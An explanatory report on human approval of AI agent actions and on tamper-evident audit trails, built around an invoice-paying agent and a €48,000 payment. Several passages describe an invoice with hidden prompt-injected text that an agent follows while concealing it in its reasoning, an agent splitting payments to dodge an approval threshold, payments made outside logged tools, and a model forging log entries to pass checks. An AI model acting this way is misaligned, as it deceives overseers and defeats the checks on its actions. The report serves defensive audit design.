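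In one example, a doctor examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the tool's answer, the patient may have unnecessary treatment. A doctor who rejects it has to reassure the patient, document the decision, justify not taking a biopsy, and take the blame if the tool turns out to be right. Doctors in this position have an incentive to agree with the tool even if they are paying full attention.

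Invoice approvers can have the same incentive. Accepting the €48,000 takes one click, while rejecting it may mean a phone call, a written explanation and an annoyed supplier. The company could reduce this imbalance by requiring the same phone call and short note for either decision.

The evidence from medicine varies in quality. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. Their biopsy recommendations were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's answer and 69.2% afterwards. Five patients are too few for a firm conclusion, but the experiment showed no sign that combining a person with an AI tool helped.

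*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* reports that, in a randomised study using written cases, a deliberately biased AI model made doctors' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the doctors explanations of the model's output did not fully solve the problem. This suggests that an agent's written explanation of why the new account on an invoice looks genuine would be a poor safeguard.

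### Giving approvers something to check

Many approval requests contain too little information for a good decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that most requests in commercial products show a single line of raw command text. Some describe what needs approval only as "this action". Even a short command can leave out what matters. For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show what the script does.

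Manji's two engineers said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data. One engineer ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automatic check had passed. Reviews that only repeated the automatic checks added little, and more text from the agent does not necessarily help.

The invoice approver likewise needs evidence that didn't come from the invoice. The request should show the supplier's account number on file, the date it was last changed, and the phone number to call, none of which the agent should be able to edit. The call to the supplier is the most valuable part of the review because it provides information that neither the agent nor a fraudster controls.

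Having approvers record their own answer before they see the agent's can also help. The sepsis article recommends an independent first assessment, and the thyroid review recommends recording the person's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. The company could then count how often approvers abandoned a correct answer after seeing the agent's, and how often seeing it prevented a mistake. Recording a separate answer takes extra time, so it makes more sense for the 11 changed accounts than for all 30 daily reviews.

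### Monitoring and rotating approvers

Singapore's framework suggests monitoring rejection rates and response times, and HEM combines similar signals into a score. These figures are easy to collect, but they are best used to decide when to examine a checkpoint more closely.

Response times are most useful for finding reviews that can't have happened. An approver who accepts a changed account after 20 seconds didn't make a phone call. A two-hour response proves much less, because the approver may have spent most of that time on something else. Manji therefore suggests recording active review time separately from waiting time.

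Rejection rates are harder to interpret. At 30 reviews a day, the approvers handle about 600 requests in a month of 20 working days, and they should reject about six if 1% are bad. But the company doesn't know what share of requests are bad, so a sudden change in the rejection rate is more informative than its level.

Rotating reviewers may help with fatigue. Anthropic's testers became much less careful after 50 requests, which supports shorter sessions. But they missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on, so replacing a tired reviewer with a fresh one wouldn't be nearly enough. The invoice approvers also have only 30 requests a day between them. For this company, the better reason to rotate is that a second person may catch problems that a colleague no longer notices or has agreed to overlook. Someone new to the job won't know the suppliers as well, though.

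### Planting bad requests

The most direct way to measure whether approvers notice fraud is to send them simulated fraud. Someone outside the approval team creates an invoice with a changed account number and puts it in the normal queue. The payment system recognises the invoice as a test and blocks the payment even if the approver accepts it, but nothing on the approver's screen shows that it is a test.

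The fakes should vary in difficulty. Players of Wauters's game missed only 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands but about a third of all threats, so a company that plants only crude forgeries will overestimate its approvers. The fakes should include an inflated amount from a genuine supplier and a duplicate invoice as well as changed bank details.

The test should also count how many legitimate requests the approvers reject, because an approver who rejects everything would catch all the planted fraud but also block every legitimate payment. In the game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

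Now suppose the approvers catch all 60 planted invoices. This doesn't show that they never miss one. If their true miss rate is *p*, and each test is independent, the chance of no misses in 60 is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The highest miss rate that still has a 5% chance of producing this result comes from:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%. You can approximate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of tests (3/60 = 5%). If the approvers had missed one of the 60, the limit would rise to nearly 8%. To show a miss rate below 1%, the company would need about 300 tests without a miss.

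Deng and colleagues report an upper limit of 3.7% on the failure rate after 100 runs with no failures. The calculation above would give about 3%, but they used a two-sided confidence interval, which is more cautious. Their method would give 6% for 60 tests with no misses. Because the result depends on the method, a contract that sets a maximum miss rate should also specify how to calculate it.

Whether a 5% miss rate is good enough depends on how common fraud is and how large the typical loss is. The company reviews 11 changed accounts a day, or 2,750 over a year of 250 working days. If 1% were fraudulent, there would be about 27 attempts a year, and one or two would get through. That might be tolerable if the typical loss were €5,000, but much less so if it were €48,000.

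The result also applies only to the conditions of the test. If three approvers handled 20 fakes each, the limit for any one of them is about 14%. If the company planted all 60 in a week, the fakes would make up more than a quarter of the queue, and the approvers would probably notice and start checking more carefully. Planting one a day would take about three months but give a more realistic answer.

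The company should tell approvers that it plants test requests, without saying when. When an approver misses one, the company should look for a fault in the process before blaming the person, since the screen may have hidden the account number or the queue may have been too long.

### Whether human approval is a real safeguard

Some financial regulators have begun to doubt that putting a person in the loop is the right way to control AI. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more. Writing about medicine, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) go further in *Who's really in the loop?*, calling human oversight more a symbolic reassurance than a real protection.

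The experiments give these doubts a good deal of support. There is also evidence that a person can make a good system worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI systems can do better on complex medical reasoning tasks than people who have access to the same systems, although these tasks cover only part of a doctor's work. A company might reasonably ask why it should pay someone to overrule software that is right more often, or whether a second AI model could do the review instead.

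One answer is that approval still establishes who is responsible. If a named person accepted the €48,000 payment, an auditor knows whom to ask and the approver has a reason to be careful. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* argues that legal writers often assume human oversight settles who is accountable, when a doctor can remain liable while in practice deferring to the machine. A court then knows from the signature whom to hold responsible, but the patient is no safer.

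Approval doesn't always establish who is responsible, either. Manji's 71 merges carried the name of a senior person, but nobody can now tell who made each decision. Approval also tends to place responsibility at the wrong level, as with an invoice clerk who had 72 seconds for each payment but didn't choose the staffing, the approval rule or the screen.

British financial firms must already make named senior managers responsible for parts of their business. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that AI exposes a gap in this system, and that the regulator's recent examples of good practice (FCA, *AI in financial services*, 2026) do little to clarify what it expects. Until regulators are clearer, firms will have to decide for themselves how to divide responsibility.

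A checkpoint can be a safeguard when the approver has time, independent evidence and the power to refuse, and when tests show that the approver uses them. The phone call about the €48,000 meets that standard better than any amount of reading on a screen. The approver should be responsible for making the call, and the finance director for the approval rules, the workload and the results of the planted tests. If those tests show that approvers miss one in five changed accounts and the director changes nothing, the director is mainly responsible for the next fraudulent payment that gets approved.

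## What an audit record must contain

Suppose an auditor asks why the company sent €48,000 three months ago to an account it had never paid before. The approver has forgotten the payment and the agent now runs on a newer model, so the company can answer only from what its software recorded at the time.

### The questions a record has to answer

The auditor will want to know:

- who asked for the work
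- which agent did it, and with which version of the model
- what authority the agent had, and which policy applied
- what information the agent had, and exactly what it requested
- who approved the request, and why
- what happened as a result
- when each step took place

Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, group the questions about a coding agent's work under four headings:

- **Accountability:** which agent, session and model produced this version of a file, and on whose instruction?
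- **Assurance:** what independent evidence shows that the change works, and is that evidence newer than the change?
- **Auditability:** can someone show that the record is complete and unaltered, and replay the decision?
- **Containment:** did sensitive data enter the record or leave the machine?

Assurance is the easiest to overlook, because a log can list everything an agent did without showing whether any of it worked. Khan and K S divided 45 sessions of a coding agent on one developer's computer into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes, and they estimate that 23.4% of these (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%) ended without any independent check, such as running the changed program, after the last edit.

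A set of rules first labelled 25.1% of the episodes as unchecked. One of the authors then inspected 30 episodes with each label. Of those labelled unchecked, 25 really were. Of those labelled checked, one was not. Correcting for both kinds of error gives:

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 = 0.234

The author who inspected the samples was also the developer. Other teams may have very different rates. The count included checks that ran and failed, which makes the agent look better, and excluded tests the developer ran by hand.

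An audit record needs separate fields for the agent's request and its result. If an agent marks an invoice "paid", that is only the agent's claim until the bank's confirmation provides independent evidence. In the same 45 sessions, 40 of the 3,548 file edits the agent requested did not go through, and a log of requests alone would have shown those 40 as done.

### What three formats require

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft dated 19 August 2026, proposes a record with 12 required and 15 optional fields. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for its Agent Governance Toolkit, defines a basic entry and a fuller one for systems with several agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) lists seven minimum items for audit events but leaves the format open. An IETF working group has since adopted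 that text under the name AI Identity Management System (AIMS).

The table uses Microsoft's fuller entry. "No general field" means the format has no standard field for the fact across all records, though a company could add it elsewhere.

| Question | Agent Audit Trail | Microsoft | AIMS minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | No general field | No general field | Required if the agent acts for a user or system |
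| Which agent? | Required, with its version | Required | Required |
| Which model? | Optional | No general field | Absent |
| Which policy version? | No general field | Optional | Absent |
| Which arguments, such as the payee? | In a required "action detail" field, whose contents vary | Optional, as a digital fingerprint | Absent |
| Who approved? | Optional | Optional | Absent |
| What happened? | Required | Optional | Absent |
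| When? | Required | Required | Required |

The seven AIMS items cover the agent; the person or system it acts for; the tool; the requested action and whether it was allowed; the time and a reference number; any risk assessment that influenced the decision; and any later withdrawal of access. These items are useful for investigating who had access to what, but much less useful for finding out where the €48,000 went.

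Microsoft's optional "outcome" field defaults to "success" if the software leaves it empty, so a payment that the bank rejected could look complete. A deployer should require the field and have the software write "unknown" until the bank responds.

Sharif's most useful addition is a required field that shows whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. A log written after a payment can't prove that anyone checked the payment first. If the decision is to refuse or escalate an action, Sharif requires the software to record that decision before the action can run. If the policy allows the action, the record can come later, unless the system is high-risk under the EU AI Act and the action changes something outside the agent. The invoice agent isn't high-risk, so the company itself would have to require a record before the agent makes an allowed payment.

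Buyers shouldn't rely on Sharif's account of the law. The draft still gives 2 August 2026, the old start date for the logging duty, and wrongly states that Article 12 requires logs to follow recognised standards.

### What goes missing when a field is optional

Without some of these fields, an auditor can't tell whether the company followed its own rules. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, classifies a company's claim as supported, contradicted or undecidable. A claim is undecidable when the records are consistent with it being either true or false.

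An audit record must identify who or what approved an action. If it shows only "approved", a reader can't tell whether the approval came from a person, another program or the agent itself. Manji's startup lost track of who had decided 71 changes to its code for this reason. Sharif's optional field covers cases where a person "intervened in or overrode" the agent's action, so a developer could reasonably leave it empty when someone accepts a payment unchanged.

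An approver's name may not be enough either. In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. Its agent sends one after a confirmation in the chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of issuing one for that email. The confirmation shows only that the chat software logged a click under someone's account. Kasselman and colleagues also do not accept such a confirmation alone as authorisation. The invoice record should therefore refer to an approval that the payment system can verify.

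An audit record must state which **policy version** the agent applied. If a company raises its approval threshold from €5,000 to €10,000 one afternoon, a €7,000 payment the agent made that day without approval may have been correct or a breach. A dated history of the rules would usually settle the question, but not if some servers received the new rules an hour after others.

An audit record of a payment must include the payee's account. Zhao proves that if the independent records leave out a detail that a person was supposed to approve, no reliable rule can confirm that the person approved it. For example, an approver might accept a €48,000 payment to a supplier's real account. In one case, the money goes there. In another, a fraudster changes the account number before the payment leaves. If the record contains only "€48,000, approved", it is identical in both cases. Confirming that the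 approver accepted the account that was paid would be wrong in the second case, and rejecting that claim would be wrong in the first, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

The bank statement would show where the money went, but not which account number the approver had accepted. The company needs both facts to discover the change.

### A complete record for the €48,000 invoice

In this example, the supplier really has changed banks. The enforcement layer writes separate entries for the request, the hold, the approval and the payment as each happens. The record below is the payment entry, which repeats the earlier facts so that an auditor can start from one place. All times are UTC on 3 November 2026.

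| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reference numbers | Record R-88412, payment P-5107 | Connects all entries for this payment |
| Requested by | Finance manager FM-01, through the daily payment run | Shows who gave the agent the job |
| Agent | Invoice agent 3.2, run 1103-A | Identifies the software and the run |
| Model and prompt | The provider's exact model version; prompt version 18 | Either can change while the agent's version number stays the same |
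| Authority | Permission PM-14: may request payment of invoices that match an order | Shows whether the request was part of the agent's job |
| Policy | Payment rules, version 12: amount of €5,000 or more; account not on file | Shows which rules caused the hold |
| Inputs | Invoice 7731, order 4410 and supplier file S-208, as they stood at 09:02 | Lets the auditor read what the agent read |
| Requested action | Pay €48,000 to supplier S-208, account ending 4417 | Fixes the amount and the payee |
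| Account on file | Ending 9052 | Shows the mismatch |
| First decision | Hold, 09:02:11 | Shows that the check came before the payment |
| Approver | AP-07, through a personal login | Identifies one person |
| Approval screen | Saved copy SC-5107 | Shows what the approver could see |
| Approver's decision and reasons | Approve, 11:40:20. "Called the supplier at 11:25 on the number we have had since 2023. Their accounts manager confirmed the change and read out 4417. We received the goods on 27 October." | Gives reasons that someone else can check |
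| Second decision | Allow, 11:41:05. AP-03 added the new account to the supplier file at 11:31 | Shows that the payment met the policy after the approval |
| Result | The bank accepted the transfer at 11:41:09, reference B-66120 | Gives evidence from outside the company |
| Writer | Enforcement layer, 11:41:10 | Shows that the agent did not write the record |

An audit record must include the payment number because the agent might request a payment in Monday's run and complete it in Wednesday's. Matching events by time works badly over such gaps. Khan and K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which one used files the other had changed. A rule that paired sessions when one started within ten minutes of the other's end found only six of them.

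An auditor can compare the facts in an approver's reasons with other evidence. If the approver mentions a call at 11:25 and a warehouse receipt dated 27 October, the auditor can look for both in the phone and warehouse records. "Checked, looks fine" gives the auditor nothing to compare. Reasons for refusals also help colleagues, who know to look for other invoices from the same fraudster if the approver writes "the supplier says it has not changed banks".

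Written reasons do not prove that the approver thought carefully or even made the call. Zhao notes that neither a confirmation nor a formal permission shows what the person understood. The saved copy of the screen helps a little because it shows whether the approver had both account numbers to compare.

A transfer can still be returned after the bank accepts it, so acceptance isn't final proof of payment. When the payment appears on the next day's statement, the accounting software should add a new entry under the same payment number.

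### Who has to produce the record

The company can only store this information if the agent's software makes it available. International experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 to discuss AI safety divided the work as follows:

- **Agent developers** build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, results and the model's reasoning. They also give users a way to inspect what the agent did.
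- **Deployers** adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs from tampering, and use them for alerts and incident response.
- **Whoever operates the orchestration layer**, the software that coordinates several agents, keeps the audit trail coherent across agents and organisations.

A deployer can't log information that the vendor's agent doesn't expose, such as the model version. Before buying the agent, the deployer should therefore ask the vendor for a sample record and try to answer the auditor's questions from it.

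The third duty matters if the company uses one agent to match invoices with orders and another to pay them. Whoever runs the coordinating software has to pass the payment number from one agent to the other. But if the supplier sends the invoices with its own agent, there may be no one coordinating both sides, and the two companies' contract would have to specify a shared reference.

*Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), an Internet-Draft, proposes an auditing layer that would connect events from separate systems. A common format probably won't be ready soon. At its meeting in San Francisco, the IETF discussed agent auditing only in an exploratory session, with time set aside to debate what a future working group should cover.

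### Whether to store the model's reasoning

Many models explain their reasoning in text before they request an action. The experts in Singapore want developers to record this text, including plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information affected its decisions. Khan and K S's system leaves it out by default, along with prompts, messages and tool output.

Stored reasoning can help engineers find a fault. If an order totals €48,000 and the model wrote "the order total is €84,000", it probably misread the figure, which the payment request alone wouldn't show. Reasoning can also show that the agent considered something it shouldn't have, such as splitting a payment to stay below the approval threshold.

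However, the model generates this explanation and may leave out what influenced the request. Suppose the invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to treat the new account as verified. The model might follow that instruction but write only that "the letterhead matches earlier invoices". An auditor who trusted this explanation would blame a convincing forgery and miss the hidden instruction.

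A better way to look for the cause is to rerun the task with one thing changed. Engineers could remove the hidden text and see whether the agent still requests the payment. They would need several runs of each version, because a model can respond differently to identical inputs. They would also need the original invoice, the prompt and access to the same model, which the provider may have withdrawn by then. The inputs are therefore more important to keep than the reasoning.

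If the company stores the model's reasoning, it should label it as the model's own account, keep it apart from the main record and delete it sooner than that record. It should never accept the reasoning as evidence that a payment was correct or that someone approved it.

### Personal data and secrets

A detailed log can become a security risk. Khan and K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records across 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 of these records were prompts from the developer, while 654 were messages from the agent and 628 were inputs to tools, so the agent had copied secrets into many more places.

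Before storing data, their system keeps only the approved fields for each type of event and replaces file names with digital fingerprints. The design also calls for a scan that replaces anything resembling a password with a placeholder. Their search for known patterns found no credentials in the resulting log, but such a search can miss a password in an unusual form.

Leaving the contents of tool calls out of the log is safer, but it also leaves out the payee, so the invoice company can't copy this method completely. It should instead write its own approved list of what to log, which would include the amount and account and exclude passwords, email text and any invoice details the record doesn't need.

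Replacing an account number with a fingerprint does not reliably hide it. A German account number has at most ten digits, so a computer can calculate the fingerprints of all the possible numbers at a bank, up to 10 billion, and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to the number before calculating its fingerprint prevents this. Access tokens, the long random codes that let an agent use a service, are much harder to guess, and Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging only their identifiers or fingerprints.

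Keeping the account number in a separate protected store is simpler. The audit record shows the last four digits and a reference, and only investigators can look up the rest. This also makes deletion easier, because the company can delete the entry in the protected store and keep the audit record if a self-employed supplier has a right to have personal data erased. For a similar purpose, Sharif proposes "tombstone" records, which replace the deleted content without breaking the link between the surrounding entries.

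The approvers have privacy interests too, since the log shows when they worked and how quickly they decided. Sharif advises recording a pseudonym or a role instead of a real name. But if three people share a role such as "finance approver", nobody can tell which of them approved the payment. A personal code such as AP-07 works better, provided the company restricts access to the list matching codes to names.

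Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks how identifying agents affects the people they act for. The invoice agent's log reveals little about the finance manager. The log of a personal assistant that books travel and medical appointments would record much of its user's private life, so its list of fields would need to be much shorter.

### Storage and retention

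Storage is rarely a good reason to leave out a field. Sharif recommends a maximum of 64 KB per record. Even if each of the 400 daily invoices produced four records of that size, the company would store only about 26 GB in a year of 250 working days. Khan and K S reduced 76.1 MB of raw logs, covering more than five months of work, to 15.2 MB. Controlling access to the logs, searching them and dealing with a leak are larger burdens than storing them.

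The company should set separate retention periods for different parts of the log:

- **The main record:** as long as the company must keep its accounts, or longer if someone could still bring a claim over the payment.
- **Full account numbers and approval screens:** as long as an investigator might need them to check the main record.
- **Raw conversations and model reasoning:** perhaps 90 days, which gives engineers time to investigate most faults.

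Ninety days could be too short for a fraud that the company discovers late, so the invoice and the prompt version belong with the main record.

Retention periods are of little use if the software discards data earlier. Six of the 45 coding sessions produced logs larger than 2 MiB, and those logs contained 48.1% of all the data. A tool that reloads only 2 MiB of history after a restart would lose part of the longest and most complicated work. The company should check for such limits in every product that handles the logs, and suspend automatic deletion as soon as anyone disputes a payment.

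## Protecting and verifying the audit trail

The audit record for the €48,000 payment shows an account ending in 4417. An auditor who opens the record three months later needs to know whether that number has changed since the day of the payment, which a hash chain can show. The chain is much less help in finding out whether the record was true to begin with, or whether the agent made other payments that nobody recorded.

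### A hash chain in three records

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, or fingerprint. The same text always gives the same code. A hash chain uses these fingerprints to link its records.

Real systems often use a function called SHA-256, which is impractical to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function:

1. Put the fields in a fixed order: amount, last four digits of the account, previous fingerprint.
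2. Multiply them by 3, 7 and 9, add the results, and keep the last four digits. That is the record's fingerprint.
3. Copy the fingerprint into the next record and repeat.

| Record | Amount | Account | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €90 | 1180 | 0000 | 270 + 8,260 + 0 = 8,530 | 8530 |
| 2 | €48,000 | 4417 | 8530 | 144,000 + 30,919 + 76,770 = 251,689 | 1689 |
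| 3 | €620 | 2035 | 1689 | 1,860 + 14,245 + 15,201 = 31,306 | 1306 |

Suppose someone later changes the account in record 2 to 9052, so that the money seems to have gone to the supplier's old account. The auditor repeats the calculation and gets 144,000 + 63,364 + 76,770 = 284,134. The fingerprint should now be 4134, but the record still contains 1689, so the check fails at record 2.

A more careful forger would also replace 1689 with 4134. Record 2 then passes, but record 3 still lists 1689 as the previous fingerprint, so the link between them fails. Correcting record 3 changes its own fingerprint to 3311, so the forger has to correct every later record in the same way.

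With the toy function, it is easy to change a record without changing its fingerprint. Changing €48,000 to €58,000 adds exactly 30,000 to the total, so the fingerprint stays at 1689. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same fingerprint.

The fixed format matters because the same facts in a different order give a different fingerprint, and the check then raises a false alarm. Accented letters can cause the same problem. *A2A-CaseVerify* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a prototype in which one program converts accented letters into codes before hashing and another leaves them unchanged. The two programs would give different fingerprints for the same record if it named a supplier called Müller.

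### What a valid chain can hide

A chain can pass every check and still mislead the auditor in four ways:

- **Someone deleted the last records.** Without record 3, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain.
- **The keeper rewrote the whole chain.** Whoever controls the log can change record 2 and recalculate everything after it. Only a person who had kept the old final fingerprint, 1306, would notice that it is now 3311.
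- **Nobody recorded the event.** If the agent pays through a logged-in browser instead of the payment tool, the chain has no gap where the payment should be.
- **The record was false when the software wrote it.** The chain then protects the false record as well as it would a true one.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the last two with coding agents. They added a hash chain to the records of a tool called aider and made the tool falsify them. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

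Records can also be incomplete without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, a widely used tool that the researchers ran exactly as released, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the records were missing calls that the model had requested. If an invoice agent's software did this, an investigator might never learn that the agent had tried to pay three accounts at once.

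Reading the log more carefully does not reliably reveal altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records and mixed them with the originals. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, caught 37% of the altered records.

### Which remedy closes which gap

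| Remedy | What it exposes or prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature on each record | Changes by anyone without the signing key | The key holder can sign a false or rewritten record |
| Signer separate from the agent | Forgery by the agent | The signer's operator can still cheat, or sign false information in good faith |
| Latest fingerprint and record count lodged with an outside party | Later rewriting, and deletion of records already counted | Records can change before the company lodges the fingerprint |
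| Sequence numbers that the payment system assigns before logging | Records lost on the way to the log | An action outside the payment system gets no number |
| Comparison with the bank's records | Unrecorded payments and false amounts or payees | The bank doesn't know who approved a payment |

Sequence numbers do little to reveal missing records if the logging software assigns them, because a log that ends at record 2 looks complete even if there was a third request. If the payment system numbers each request before it is logged, the auditor can see that the system issued number 3 and ask where the record went.

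The more often the company lodges a fingerprint of its records with an outside party, the less time anyone has to alter them undetected. With daily lodging, the person who keeps the records can still rewrite today's entries until the next fingerprint is lodged. Hourly lodging reduces that window to an hour. The outside party needs only the fingerprint and the record count, not the payment details.

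The company can also combine the day's fingerprints in pairs, and keep pairing the results until one fingerprint is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. If the agent produces 1,600 records a day, an auditor needs only about 11 other fingerprints to confirm that a particular record is in the tree, and doesn't have to see the other payments.

Organizations that sign their audit records need a plan for stolen keys. *GAR for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft format for audit records, corrected its procedure so that a company whose key is stolen no longer has to re-sign records it has already committed. Re-signing an old log would be hard to distinguish from rewriting it.

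Of the five remedies, only comparison with an independent record can find a payment made entirely outside the company's own systems. Dai and colleagues tested this approach with a second log, kept by a process that the agent's software did not control. The log recorded the traffic between that software and the model, along with the programs the agent started.

On 84 new runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, the second log exposed 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on the unaltered records, although it did reveal real calls that SWE-agent had lost. The model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls matched the second log exactly, which would help if a company rewrote both of its logs. These were short coding tasks, so the figures don't carry over to payments, but the method has three lessons for the invoice agent:

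- **Expect some harmless differences.** On an earlier set, the rules chosen in advance flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most had the same innocent cause, and only one was still flagged once the researchers had added exceptions. A bank statement will likewise contain fees and returned transfers.
- **Use each bank entry only once.** A model that knew the rules copied genuine sentences to create false entries, and all 35 passed. After the researchers let each entry in the second log match only one record, all 50 further attempts failed. If two payment records can match the same bank transfer, a duplicate will pass too.
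- **Get the evidence from its source.** In one test, the agent's software changed a failed result to a pass before the model saw it, so the log of model traffic contained the same lie. The exit code of the program itself gave the lie away in all 11 cases. The company should therefore use the bank's statement, not an accounting system that gets its figures from the agent.

A buyer probably won't find a second log in the product. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

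### Microsoft's specification

Microsoft's *Audit Logging & Compliance*, a tutorial for its Agent Governance Toolkit, calls for a "tamper-proof log". The toolkit's audit specification claims only that changes will be detectable, but some important changes are not detectable.

Under version 1.0, the software sorts nine fields alphabetically, removes extra spaces and calculates a SHA-256 fingerprint. To check the chain, it recalculates each fingerprint and compares each link with the previous record. The nine fields include the agent, action, result and time, but not the approver, the fingerprint of the action's arguments or the policy version. Microsoft warns that someone can change these last three without invalidating the chain, and tells users not to rely on them to detect tampering.

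The nine fields also omit the policy's decision and the rule that matched. Someone could change the decision from "deny" to "allow", or replace one approver with another, and the log would still pass verification.

The approver was deliberately left out of the fingerprint. The contributor who added the three fields, sunilp (2026), explains in *feat(audit): add arguments_hash, approver_did, policy_version to AuditEntry* that including them would have stopped older records from verifying. Microsoft accepted the change on 22 May 2026 and plans to protect the fields in version 1.1, with a version marker so that software can check old and new records differently. Breaking every existing log would have been worse, but a deployer who sees an approver field could easily assume that the chain already protects it.

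A simple workaround is for the deployer to put a second copy of the approver, the payee's account and the policy decision in the general "data" field, which is one of the nine. Having the approver sign the action, as Schrock proposes, would be stronger, because whoever keeps the log couldn't forge the signature.

Two of Microsoft's other safeguards are also weaker than they look. The specification relies on "sequential entry IDs" to reveal missing records, but defines those IDs as random codes, so a missing one leaves no gap. It also describes storing fingerprints in an outside system, but the current software doesn't do this and marks them as stored locally instead.

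Microsoft's *Releases* lists no fix for any of this up to version 4.1.0, dated 9 June 2026. A deployer with a newer version can test for a fix in a few minutes by changing the approver in a test record and running the check.

### When the company can't write to the log

Microsoft's software queues events before storing them. The queue holds 1,024 events by default, and when it is full, each new event replaces the oldest. If storage fails just before the daily payment run and each of the 400 invoices produces four events, the software loses about 576 of the 1,600 events, or everything on the first 144 invoices.

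An event that never reaches storage never joins the hash chain, so the chain still passes verification. The software counts the lost events, so the company knows how many are missing but not which ones. Microsoft lists the drop-oldest rule as a defence against flooding, and it does stop the software from running out of memory. But an attacker could make a fraudulent payment and then flood the queue with trivial events to push out the evidence.

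The specification contradicts itself on whether work should continue when storage fails. One section forbids audit capture from blocking decisions, but another states that actions "cannot be authorized without audit capture", and a third requires the software to audit every relevant action. The ordinary call for writing a record also isn't allowed to report an error, so the payment tool might not detect that the write had failed.

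Other designs deal with this differently:

- Sharif's format, described earlier, requires the software to record an escalation before the action can run, but most allowed actions can run first.
- Kühlewind and Birkholz want important records registered with an outside log before they leave the company's systems, or as soon as the network allows.
- BIAN advertises "fail-closed execution", meaning that an action without verifiable authority doesn't run. A buyer should ask whether a failed log write also stops it.

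Blocking an action until the software has recorded it adds little delay when everything works. Microsoft aims to log a single entry in under 50 milliseconds in 99% of cases. At that speed, 1,600 entries would add at most about 80 seconds to a day's work.

The main drawback of requiring a working log is that the agent stops when the log fails, so an attacker who can disable the log can halt all payments. For supplier invoices, a day's delay is usually better than an unrecorded €48,000 payment. For an agent that controls medical equipment, stopping could do more harm than a missing record, so it should continue and keep an emergency log on the device.

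The invoice company can limit the delays by waiting only for the records it needs at that moment:

1. Before each payment, the enforcement layer shall save the request and approval to storage the agent can't change. If it can't confirm the save, it shall hold the payment.
2. After the bank responds, it shall save the result. If that fails, it shall make no further payments until someone has checked the bank account.
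3. It can lodge fingerprints outside the company up to an hour late. After that, it shall alert the finance manager.
4. A refusal or an order to stop shall take effect immediately, even if the log is down.

The first rule would need extra work with Microsoft's toolkit. The specification defines a forced flush, which exports all waiting events at once and reports whether it finished in time. The payment could wait for the flush, but the company should test what the flush reports when storage is broken.

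### Trails that cross organisations

Suppose the supplier has an agent that issues invoices. The supplier's agent, the company's agent and the bank would each have a log of only part of the transaction. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a similar case, in which a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-refundable business-class ticket. The mistake could lie with the user's agent, the booking agency's or the airline's.

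In one architecture, each participant records what it did and attaches a reference number shared by all participants. The records cover conversations with people, actions, transfers of authority to another agent, and changes in what an agent may do. A bank, for example, would record the payment request as it arrived rather than rely on the agent's description. A separate auditing service signs and stores the records.

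Attestation and transparency logs also make these records more trustworthy. Attestation gives evidence of which software produced a record and how it was configured at the time. A transparency log is an append-only list that issues a receipt for each entry, so nobody can later deny that the record existed. Neither shows that the information in a record is true, because a verified copy of the payment software can still receive a false account number.

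Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture doesn't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the parties collude. A shared reference number also reveals business information, such as how many companies took part in a deal, so they suggest using different numbers with different partners. The draft leaves the record formats for later work.

*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) specifies a transparency log in much more detail. The platform that registers an agent signs the entries, so the agent can't forge them. But a log only has to accept five events, all about the agent's identity: creation, suspension, reinstatement, retirement and revocation. It could therefore show that the invoice agent was properly registered on 3 November but contain nothing about the €48,000.

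The platform could also cheat by showing different versions of the log to different people. Hood proposes that outside witnesses countersign the log, but the draft leaves the rules for witnesses, and for agents that work across platforms, to a later version. If the log is unreachable, a company can rely on an older saved proof, which might predate the agent's suspension.

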